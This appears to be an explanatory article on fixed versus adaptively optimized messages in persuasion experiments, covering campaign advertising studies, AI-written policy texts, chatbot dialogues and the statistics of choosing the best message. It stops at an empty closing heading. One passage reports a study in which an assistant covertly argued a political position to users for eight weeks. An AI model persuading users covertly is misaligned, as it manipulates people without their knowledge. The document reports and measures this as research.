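# Fixed and adaptively optimized messages in persuasion experiments

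## What separates a fixed message from an adaptively optimized one?

Persuasion experiments measure how much a message changes what people believe, prefer or intend to do. In some experiments, researchers settle the full content of a *fixed* message beforehand and give it to everyone in the same condition. In others, a procedure chooses or writes an *adaptive* message using information about listeners or their responses. Vargiu and Nai point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that conversations with AI chatbots, which are adaptive, have moved voters more than political advertising does on average. But conversations also differ from advertisements in their length, the information they carry and the attention they demand, so the comparison does not show how much adaptation contributes.

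In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each advertisement was a fixed message, because everyone assigned to it watched the same video regardless of their party, home state or objections.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. In the treated group, OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 Turbo received this description, the participant's rating of how true the theory was, and an instruction to change the participant's mind. The model and the participant then had three rounds of conversation, with the model responding each time to what the participant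 had just written. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) counted 1,401,466 words of chatbot text in the published transcripts, all generated from a single one-paragraph prompt.

### How a randomized persuasion experiment works

Experiments use a computer to randomly assign people either to get a message or to join a *control group*, which does not get it. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the message or from chance. Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who did not would reveal little about the advertisement, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, a candidate's supporters may watch more of that candidate's videos. The *treatment effect* is the average outcome among people who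 got the message minus the average in the control group.

Control groups usually get something else to watch or do. Coppock and colleagues showed theirs a car insurance advertisement, and Costello and colleagues had theirs talk with the AI about a neutral topic. Both groups therefore watch a video or chat with a machine, and only the content differs. The control group also shows how much belief would have changed anyway. In the first conspiracy study, belief fell by about 1% in the control group and 21% in the treated group, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that 1% as persuasion.

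Most outcomes are answers on a scale. In the first study of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, participants who read a text by a language model were 3.62 points more favorable to a smoking ban than the control group, on a 101-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions, ran from 1.92 to 5.32. Some studies instead ask participants how persuasive a message seems, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate actual persuasion.

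The same effect can look large or small depending on the units used. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued openly, in a single conversation, against each participant's view of universal basic income. This moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). When the researchers treated one survey item as a yes-or-no ballot question, the same conversation shifted 21 percentage points of the vote. A percentage point of the vote is one voter in a hundred, while a percentage point on a 0–100 attitude scale is one step on that scale, which may not change any votes.

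A treatment effect also depends on whether participants receive the message. In another arm of the same experiment, an everyday assistant argued covertly about basic income over eight weeks, whenever a conversation gave it an opportunity. For forty percent of the participants in that arm, the subject never came up. Velez and colleagues correctly counted them anyway, since dropping them would have undone the random assignment. The resulting estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is therefore the effect of being given the modified assistant, rather than of reading its arguments.

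To *preregister* a study, researchers file a public, dated plan of its hypotheses, materials and analysis before they see the data. This guards against selective reporting. Researchers who can choose among outcomes and subgroups after seeing the data will often find something that looks like an effect, and journals may then print only the striking results. Coppock and colleagues worked out what readers would have seen if only the statistically significant results among their 59 experiments had been published: a large negative effect in May, a large positive one in the autumn and two more negative ones. The positive effect was 0.43 points on a five-point scale, according to their *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. The average over all the experiments was 0.049.

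Preregistering predictions makes failed ones visible. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) preregistered a ranking of four kinds of AI message, from least to most persuasive: a generic text, a text fitted to the reader's recorded attributes, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model draws out the participant's own reasons for changing. Two experiments with about 1,800 people each found effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither the fitted texts nor the conversations clearly beat the generic text.

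An adaptive message has no finished text to preregister. Because every conversation differs, Wardle and colleagues ask whether the intervention is the prompt, the model, or the exchange between the model and the participant. They want researchers to preregister the prompts and a plan for analyzing transcripts, and to disclose the model version. They also object that a randomized trial cannot control the chatbot's side of the conversation. That is true, but random assignment still allows researchers to estimate the average effect of talking to a particular model under a particular prompt. It does not identify which of the model's sentences caused the effect.

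### Three questions about adaptation

The word "adaptive" covers procedures with little in common. They can be classified by what they search through, what signal guides the search, and whom they choose a message for.

A search may cover a few finished messages, as when a campaign runs an *A/B test*, a randomized comparison of two or more advertisements to see which works best on average. At the other extreme, it may cover anything a language model can write. The wider search can find better messages, but it also includes many that nobody has tested on people.

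In an A/B test, the signal is the average result for each message. Microtargeting relies on recorded attributes such as age, party or personality. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, researchers gave GPT-4 such attributes, deliberately using wrong ones in one condition to check whether accuracy mattered. A chatbot can use the listener's replies. It can also use a model's prediction of which response would be most persuasive, as in the chatbots Vargiu and Nai describe.

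The choice of message may apply to everyone, a group, one person or a single turn of a conversation. Choosing turn by turn used to require a human canvasser. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that AI agents texting with voters could hold thousands of conversations in a day.

The usual labels can obscure how the answers combine. An advertisement that won an A/B test reaches the public as a fixed message, although a search produced it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* divides experiments into "one-shot", where the model produces a single static text, and "interactive", where it converses over several turns. A microtargeted letter is one-shot by that division, but it is also adaptive. A message can also be adaptive without being optimized. The conspiracy chatbot fitted its arguments to each believer,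 but no step of the procedure compared alternative replies by how much belief they changed.

### Five quantities

The effect of message m on listener x, written t(m,x), is the listener's outcome after the message minus the outcome the same listener would have had without it. A positive value means the message moved the listener in the intended direction. Nobody can observe t(m,x) directly for one person, because each person either gets the message or does not, so experiments estimate averages of it.

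Take a population of two equally large groups and three messages with these effects:

| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Five different numbers could each answer the question of how persuasive these messages are.

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | mean of t(m,x) over all messages and listeners | 2.33 |
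| Best single message | the highest average any one message reaches when everyone gets it | 3 |
| Tailored average | mean over listeners, each getting the message that works best on them | 5 |
| Best dialogue strategy | mean effect of the best plan for what to say at each turn, given the replies so far | at least 5 |
| Largest effect | the highest t(m,x) for any message and any listener | 6 |

The best single message does at least as well as the overall average, because the highest of several numbers is never below their mean. Tailoring does at least as well as the best single message, because each listener gets the message that works best on them, so the average across listeners is at least as high. For example, message C gives everyone 3, but group 1 could have had 6 from A and group 2 could have had 4 from B.

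The same comparison appears in medicine, with treatments in place of messages. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?*, compare the best single treatment with an "ideal rule" that gives each patient whichever of two treatments works better for that patient. The best rule based on recorded attributes falls between the two, because attributes seldom identify a person's best treatment perfectly. The gain from tailoring can be zero even when effects vary a good deal. If message C had effects of 7 and 5, it would be the best choice for both groups, and knowing a listener's group would not improve the choice.

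A dialogue strategy, which is a plan for a whole conversation, also has a counterpart in medicine. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) defines a dynamic treatment regime as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point, where each rule takes the patient's history so far and returns the next treatment. The optimal regime is the one with the highest expected final outcome. If arguments replace treatments, the definition describes a persuader who decides what to say next based on the replies.

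*Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) sets out the plans for the smallest case, which has two stages, two options at each stage and a yes-or-no result in between. For example, a persuader chooses one of two opening arguments, one of two follow-ups to use if the listener accepts the opening, and one of two to use if the listener rejects it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. Four of these plans are fixed scripts because they use the same follow-up whatever the listener answers. Since the eight plans include these four scripts, the best plan is at least as good as the best script.

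By the same reasoning, the best dialogue strategy does at least as well as the tailored average if the persuader is free to deliver a single message and stop, and knows as much about the listener at the start as the person doing the tailoring. A chatbot often knows less at the start. In the example, it could make up for this by first asking a question whose answer shows which group the listener is in, provided the question itself does no harm.

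The largest effect describes one listener, not an average across listeners. A listener's *worst case* is the highest effect any allowed message could have on them, which is 6 for someone in group 1 and 4 for someone in group 2. The largest effect is the highest of these worst cases. It is at least as high as the tailored average and, if allowed messages include whole conversations, at least as high as the effect of the best dialogue strategy. An experiment that reports only an average effect does not measure the largest effect.

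### What a noisy search loses

The ordering from the overall average up to the best dialogue strategy assumes that the searcher knows every t(m,x), but real searchers work from estimates. Suppose a campaign tests A and C on samples of voters and, because of chance errors, estimates their average effects at 4.5 and 3.5. The campaign runs A, whose true average effect is 2. That is less than the 2.33 it could have expected from picking one of the three messages at random.

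*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the errors in such a case. The estimate for the winner, A, is 2.5 above A's true effect and 1.5 above the true effect of C, the better message. The difference, 1, is the *regret*, or the effect lost by running A instead of C. The overestimate is the *winner's curse*. It tends to occur even when each estimate is right on average, because picking the highest one favors messages with lucky errors.

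Tailoring can also fail because the persuader misidentifies the listener's group. Let p be the share of listeners, the same in both groups, whom the persuader places correctly. The average effect is 5 for correctly placed listeners and −1 for misplaced ones, because group 1 then gets B, with an effect of 0, and group 2 gets A, with an effect of −2. The overall average is therefore 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1. Guessing at random, with p = 1/2, gives an average of 2. Tailoring does better than sending C to everyone, which has an average effect of 3, only when p is above two-thirds.

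Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, showed that the loss from using an estimated rule instead of the optimal one has an upper bound that depends on the prediction error of the underlying model. *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments* (2017) notes that a small prediction error therefore means a small loss. When the predictions are poor, the bound guarantees little. In conversation, a misjudged reply can also put the listener off altogether. Wardle and colleagues quote a participant in the conspiracy study who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

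Argyle and colleagues found that fitted texts and conversations did no better than a generic text, and a result like this has two possible explanations. The same arguments may work best on nearly everyone, so that even a perfect search would have gained little, or people may differ and GPT-4 failed to find what suited them. Average effects cannot show which explanation is right, as a formula from Galanter and colleagues for yes-or-no outcomes demonstrates. If 40% of the people who see one advertisement support a candidate, and 45% of those who see another do, then giving each person the better of the two could raise support above 45% by anywhere from 0 to 40 percentage points.

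## How much do fixed messages change people's minds?

Much of the evidence on fixed messages comes from US election campaigns that let researchers randomly choose which voters get a mailing, phone call, advertisement or visit. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field studies and ran nine new ones. Their best estimate is that these messages have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

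### Campaign contact in real elections

The results of the earlier studies, most of them randomized experiments, varied with the kind of election and the timing. Effects are in percentage points of the vote.

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
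| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that contact in the last two months persuaded about one voter in 800. The interval around this estimate is narrow mainly because of a single mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives that experiment about 70% of the total weight. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That is still a small effect, but less certain than the pooled figure suggests.

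Few earlier studies measured face-to-face persuasion precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran field experiments with Working America, a labor organization that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers visited everyone in the study and began with the same introduction. Once the right person had answered the door, they talked about either the candidates or an unrelated topic. The researchers could then compare only people who had answered, so people who never heard the message didn't dilute the effect. When they combined their new results with the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact near a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

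The canvassing message was only partly fixed, because canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then discussed the candidates' records on it. Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the result, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia.

Contacting voters many months before a general election often worked at first. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised support by 5.4 points, but the effect disappeared within a week. Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race gained 5.9 points in late summer, but that gain had disappeared by election day, and canvassing later in the campaign had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman think this is because party labels settle most voters' choices, and because by the autumn voters have already heard the arguments they care about.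 In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to guide their choice.

The evidence for those two exceptions is uneven. The interval for primaries includes zero, and 12 of the 23 ballot-measure estimates come from one study of mailings. The average for early contact is clearly positive only when the researchers leave out one study with seven estimates.

A few campaigns did persuade voters close to a general election, after unusual efforts to find the right audience. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate race, a group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who supported abortion rights, telling them that the incumbent did not consistently share their view. This moved the vote by 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman also report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that Working America gained 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race by using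 early experiments to choose whom to visit. That figure is less certain than the experimental results because the later canvassing was not randomized.

Campaigns spend much of their money on television and online advertising, yet only four of the 29 estimates from the last two months concern it. The two television estimates are −0.39 and 1.22 points, and the two online estimates are 0 and 1.10. All four intervals include a gain of more than a point. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a field experiment that showed digital advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share with reasonably high precision.

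### Testing presidential advertisements week by week

Television advertisements miss many of the people they target. Coppock and colleagues avoided this problem by showing advertisements in a survey, and at least 92% of the people assigned to watch one later recalled seeing a campaign advertisement. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day in 2016, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 people and repeated the experiment with new advertisements. Besides the small gain in favorability, a single advertisement moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its makers wanted, but this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

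Because the design stayed the same every week, the researchers could also test whether some advertisements worked much better than others. Estimates from samples of this size vary by chance, so they used a *random-effects meta-analysis*, which separates differences between true effects from sampling noise. They estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.07 points on the five-point favorability scale and 2 percentage points on the vote. They could not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect.

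Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and advertisements from outside groups worked about as well as those from candidates. People in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded much like everyone else. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern. General-election advertisements moved favorability slightly more than primary ones. This difference is too imprecise to be strong evidence, but it runs against the idea that people are easier to persuade in primaries.

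The description "small regardless of context" fits the effects on favorability better than the effects on vote intentions. For vote intentions, the estimated standard deviation across advertisements is nearly three times the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, about one advertisement in forty would move vote intentions by 4.7 points or more. That would matter in a close election, although the true standard deviation could be much smaller than the estimate.

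### Single messages written by AI models

Short texts about policy have had larger effects than advertisements about candidates. In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). They then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinion on one of the questions. Some had read a message by a model, some had read one by a human, and the control group had read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinions 5.77 percentage points toward its position on a 0–100 scale.

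Several features of the study favor large effects. The researchers chose questions on which earlier participants had been persuadable and neither party's supporters held extreme views. They measured opinions immediately after people read the message. The result therefore does not show that a language model writes better than a campaign's advertising team.

The study mainly tested whether larger models are more persuasive. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to two commercial systems of undisclosed size, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters went with an effect about 2.9 points larger. Much of this gain came among the smaller models, however, and the two commercial systems did not significantly outperform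 a model with 7 billion parameters.

Larger models may be more persuasive because they more reliably write messages that are readable, stay on the topic and argue for the assigned side. The researchers scored each message on these criteria. Small models often failed to meet them, while the commercial systems always succeeded. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers no longer found a significant relationship between model size and persuasion. But they had not randomly assigned the scores, so something else that improves with size could be responsible.

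The best-fitting curve implied that a model with ten times the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain less than one more point. It also implied a ceiling of about 12 points for the average single message, though some individual messages could exceed it. Another curve, which fitted somewhat less well, implied a gain of perhaps 5 points for much larger models. Both projections concern only model size, and the researchers had not trained any of the models to persuade.

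None of the models significantly outperformed the human-written messages, which the researchers had chosen because they had worked in an earlier study. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* reached a similar result by pooling 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Because every comparison was with a human persuader, this difference does not show how much either one changed people's minds, which could be a lot or not at all.

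The results of the seven studies also varied, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The meta-analysis included too few studies to establish the reasons. The difference between single messages and conversations was not significant on its own. It became large and significant only when the analysis also adjusted for the topic and the model, which meant fitting five comparisons to 12 data points. Noise can easily look like a pattern in such an analysis. The Decoder reports a much larger study in which AI conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text.

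### Why one message per condition is not enough

Hackenburg and colleagues had each model write 30 messages, three on each question. If each had written only one, a weak model might have ranked first because its message happened to be unusually good. The same problem affects any experiment that compares two types of message using one example of each. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) liken this to testing whether men and women differ by comparing one man with one woman.

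Suppose researchers want to know whether stories persuade better than statistics, and they write one text of each kind. The difference they observe has three parts:

observed difference = difference between the types + difference between these two texts + sampling error

Adding participants reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the difference between the two texts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' results, the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, even after allowing for the question and the model. With that much variation, two texts of the same type would differ in effect by more than 3 points over half the time. A large enough experiment would find that difference statistically significant, and a reader could easily mistake it for a difference between types.

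The psychologist Herbert Clark identified the same error in language research in 1973. Researchers were testing a few words or sentences and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistical tests allowed for the possibility that other participants might respond differently, but not that other words might change the results. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Here, *fixed* is a statistical term for a factor whose tested examples are the only ones of interest, and is unrelated to whether a message is fixed or adaptive. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended, so a test meant to produce them 5% of the time would do so at least half the time.

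Schuurman (2011), summarizing later replies to Clark, explains that careful matching reduces the problem. In a persuasion study, researchers can write one text and change only the feature they want to test, so both versions share the same topic and arguments. But the same change may make one text more persuasive and another less, and researchers cannot detect this from a single pair.

Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs brought the argument to persuasion research in 1983. *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999) recounts that they asked researchers to use several messages of each type and to treat differences between messages as a source of random variation. Messages treated as a *random factor* are considered a sample from a larger population, as participants already are. The uncertainty of the result then reflects the number of messages as well as the number of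 people. In the example above, the difference between single texts has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. With 25 texts of each type, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

*The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues that using many messages from the start is more dependable and efficient than another proposed approach, which was to keep running single-message studies and combine them later. Most researchers continued to test one message per type, so O'Keefe and Hoeken had to rely mostly on such studies. They reanalyzed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's arguments. The better option typically had a small advantage, a correlation of about 0.10, meaning the choice explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses.

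This advantage was also unreliable. For each design choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect of the next similar study should fall 95% of the time. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included both positive and negative effects. Stories, for instance, beat other formats by an average correlation of 0.07, but the range ran from −0.11 to 0.24. A persuader who follows the average advice will therefore sometimes pick the worse message. Specifying the audience or topic more narrowly seldom made the advice more reliable, although only half of the design choices had enough studies to check. The studies differed in participants and topics as well as texts, so wording alone cannot explain all of this variation.

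### Do small averages show that people are hard to persuade?

Concluding from the campaign studies that people are hard to persuade requires assuming that the situations tested are typical and that the messages tested are about as persuasive as messages can be.

The first assumption looks doubtful. Most voters already have a strong guide when they choose between a Republican and a Democrat shortly before an election. Effects were larger on ballot measures and on the policy questions Hackenburg and colleagues used. Most of the campaign studies also measured the effect of one additional contact or advertisement on people who had already seen many, so they cannot establish what an entire campaign achieves.

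A small average effect can hide a much stronger message, so the second assumption does not follow from it. The low variation that Coppock and colleagues found is better evidence for that assumption. If powerful advertisements were common, some of the 49 should have stood out. But 49 advertisements are too few to rule out rare successes. Even if the researchers had measured every effect perfectly and found none above some high level, up to about 6% of similar advertisements could still exceed it. The sample sets no such limit on other kinds of message.

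Advertisements can have similar average effects even when people respond to them differently. Coppock and colleagues compared groups by party and state, but they did not measure personality or interest in politics. Strong opposite reactions could still have canceled out within those groups.

Professionals made the advertisements, and the researchers picked those with the most spending and news coverage, so they were not a random sample of what a campaign could have said. This gives the pessimistic view some support, since people with large budgets and strong reasons to succeed had not found anything much better. However, careful selection also removes weak drafts, so the finished advertisements may vary less than the ideas the campaigns started with. The campaigns may also have chosen partly by professional judgment, which can miss a more effective message. Kalla and Broockman likewise leave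 open the possibility that campaigns could develop more persuasive messages than those tested.

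## How much is gained by testing many messages and using the best?

Testing several messages helps only if some work better than others. The 49 advertisements from 2016 were too few to show how much better the best ones are. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 617 advertisements that 51 campaign organizations tested on more than 500,000 people.

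### How much do campaign advertisements differ?

The organizations supported Democratic candidates in the 2018 and 2020 US elections and hired a technology company, Swayable, to test their videos. In each of 146 experiments, some people watched one of the videos and a control group watched a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving. Everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

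Swayable provided every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not hold back their failures. Three of the eight authors worked for Swayable, which has an interest in showing that testing is worthwhile, but the team preregistered its analyses and reported where it departed from the plans.

Effects in the table are in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance.

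| Elections | People per advertisement | Average effect | Spread | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2020, presidency | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The paper's text rounds the 2018 spread to 1.5. The 2018 average is less reliable than the spread, because people in the control group more often answered "no opinion" and the researchers dropped those answers. Dropping them could shift the estimates for all the advertisements in an experiment, but by about the same amount.

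For presidential advertisements, these figures are much more precise than the 2016 estimates. Before rounding, the average is 0.85 and the spread is 0.34, so about one advertisement in forty would move the vote by at least 1.5 points. The 2016 figures implied that about one in forty would move it by at least 4.7 points.

These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Across the three sets of elections, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects is about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average persuades about one and a half times as many people as an average one.

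### Can anyone pick the winners without a test?

A campaign would not need to test its advertisements if it could recognize the good ones. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether advertisements had larger effects when they had features that scholars and campaign professionals consider important, such as attacking the opponent, stirring anger, citing facts, using a testimonial or looking expensive. Research assistants rated each video on these features.

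In 39 comparisons, only one advertisement feature, how "pushy" the ad was, had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where the researchers measured it. Pushiness predicted how favorably people viewed the candidate, but not how they would vote. Mentioning facts about a candidate was associated with higher favorability in the lower-level races of both years, but not in the presidential race.

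Hewitt and colleagues think the reason is that a feature's value depends on the circumstances. Voters interpret an advertisement in light of the other messages they have heard, so praising a candidate's experience may work best just after an opponent has attacked it. Poor measurement is a less likely explanation. The assistants often disagreed about pushiness, but features they agreed on, such as the speaker's gender, predicted no better. The campaigns also chose the features themselves. If they used testimonials only when they had a good witness, for example, the comparison could not show what adding a testimonial to another advertisement would do.

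Professional judgment is a poor substitute for testing messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues, including legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. They asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects, and both groups did barely better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messaging, but neither experience nor expertise in an issue made their predictions more accurate.

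Some of this poor performance may be due to noise in the survey estimates used to score the predictions. The survey collected 67,215 responses, including those of the control group, which is fewer than 400 per message. With so few responses, even someone who knew the true effects would often disagree with the estimates. But the same noise affected the public's score, and the practitioners still did not do meaningfully better. In another study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all groups overestimated the effects. Expertise may help on some topics, but the larger study suggests that a campaign that chooses messages by instinct will do little better than one that picks at random.

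### How much better is the best of several messages?

Picking one message at random gives the average effect, M. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation T, and a campaign tests n messages. If the test had no error, the winner's expected effect would be:

M + T·c(n)

The multiplier c(n) is the average distance above the mean, in standard deviations, of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so each further gain requires many more messages.

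A real test has sampling error. If S is the standard deviation of the error in each message's result, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(T² + S²), which is larger than T. The highest measured effect is therefore, on average:

M + √(T² + S²)·c(n)

Only part of the winner's lead is real. True differences account for a share T²/(T² + S²) of the variation in the results, and on average the same share of any message's lead over the others is real. Multiplying the winner's measured lead by this share gives its expected true effect:

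M + T²·c(n)/√(T² + S²)

For the lower races of 2020, M is about 1.2 and T about 0.5. Suppose a campaign tests ten advertisements with S = 1. The best of the ten would have an expected effect of 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.54, or 2.0 points. The advertisement that wins the noisy test has an expected effect of 1.5 points, but appears to have an effect of 2.9. The campaign loses about 0.4 points by sometimes picking the wrong advertisement, and the winner's curse makes its choice look 1.4 points better than it is.

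An error of this size is realistic. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, after adjusting for what people said about their politics beforehand, then S = 1 requires 400 viewers per advertisement. Testing more advertisements leaves fewer viewers for each one. The next table shows the results when a campaign divides 4,000 viewers among different numbers of advertisements, with T still 0.5.

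| Advertisements | Viewers for each | S | True gain over the average | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 4.5 |

Beyond about ten advertisements, testing more reduces the true gain, while the apparent gain keeps rising. If a campaign tested 40 advertisements on 4,000 people, the advertisement that scored best would appear to be 4.5 points better than the average, but its real advantage would be about a quarter of a point.

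The value of testing also depends on the kind of message. Effects varied much more among the AI-written policy texts in Hackenburg and colleagues' study than among campaign advertisements. The standard deviation among the policy texts was 3.42 points, so researchers who could identify the best of ten texts by the same model on the same question would gain about 5.3 points over the average text. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect.

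All these figures assume a bell curve. If a few exceptional messages are much better than a bell curve would predict, a wide search could gain more.

### Correcting the winner's score

A campaign can correct for the winner's curse without collecting more data by using *shrinkage*, which moves each measured effect toward the average of all the messages and moves noisier measurements further. In the example, true differences account for 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or one-fifth, of the variance in the results. The winner's measured lead of 1.7 points over the average therefore shrinks to about 0.3, and its estimated effect falls from 2.9 to 1.5.

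Shrinkage can change the ranking of messages, including which one wins, only when they have different numbers of viewers. Suppose one advertisement scores 3.0 with an error of 1, and another scores 2.4 with an error of 0.3. Their shrunken estimates are about 1.6 and 2.1, so the second advertisement is the better choice. The method works well only if the campaign has a reasonable estimate of T and the messages are similar enough to share an average. It could underestimate an exceptional message that has little in common with the others.

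Another remedy is to test the winner again on new people. The new result also has some error, but nobody picked the message because of it, so the result is right on average. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes such a retest from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A message appealing to reciprocity had increased people's intentions to follow health guidelines more than a standard message did. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant advantage. The first result may have been luck, or opinions about the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

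A useful retest must be large. With the same variation in answers as before, a campaign needs about 3,200 viewers and 3,200 people in the control group to measure an effect to within one percentage point. The retest can keep a campaign from spending heavily on an advertisement that does not work, but it does not make the winning advertisement more persuasive.

### What is testing worth to a campaign?

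Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign that could spend all its money on airtime or use some of it for testing. Based on earlier research and figures from practitioners, they assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and each test participant costs $2.50. They also used their estimate that the spread of advertisements' effects is about half the average effect. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend about 10 to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements.

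| Budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The larger campaign has five times the budget but gains almost ten times as many extra votes, because it can afford a better test and shows the winning message to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

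These gains require much larger tests than most campaigns in the archive ran. For example, 12% of $5 million is $600,000, which would pay for 20 advertisements and 120,000 participants, or 6,000 per advertisement. The real tests averaged between 348 and 717 participants per advertisement. Smaller tests would still help but would pick the wrong advertisement more often.

In their simulations, Hewitt and colleagues also assumed that all advertisements have smaller effects on television than in surveys, by the same proportion, so an advertisement that is 50% better than average in a survey is also 50% better than average on television. They assumed smaller effects because the effects of real campaign contact are often near zero.

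According to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has tested this assumption, because doing so would require measuring the effects of many advertisements in the field. The assumption could fail if the effects that are strongest at first also fade fastest, since the surveys measured opinions right after the video. There is some evidence that rankings are stable over time. When the researchers reanalyzed earlier studies, policy advertisements that did better in a first test also tended to do better in a second test six months later. But both tests were surveys, so they cannot show which advertisements would win the most votes in an election.

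### Tests that adapt as results arrive

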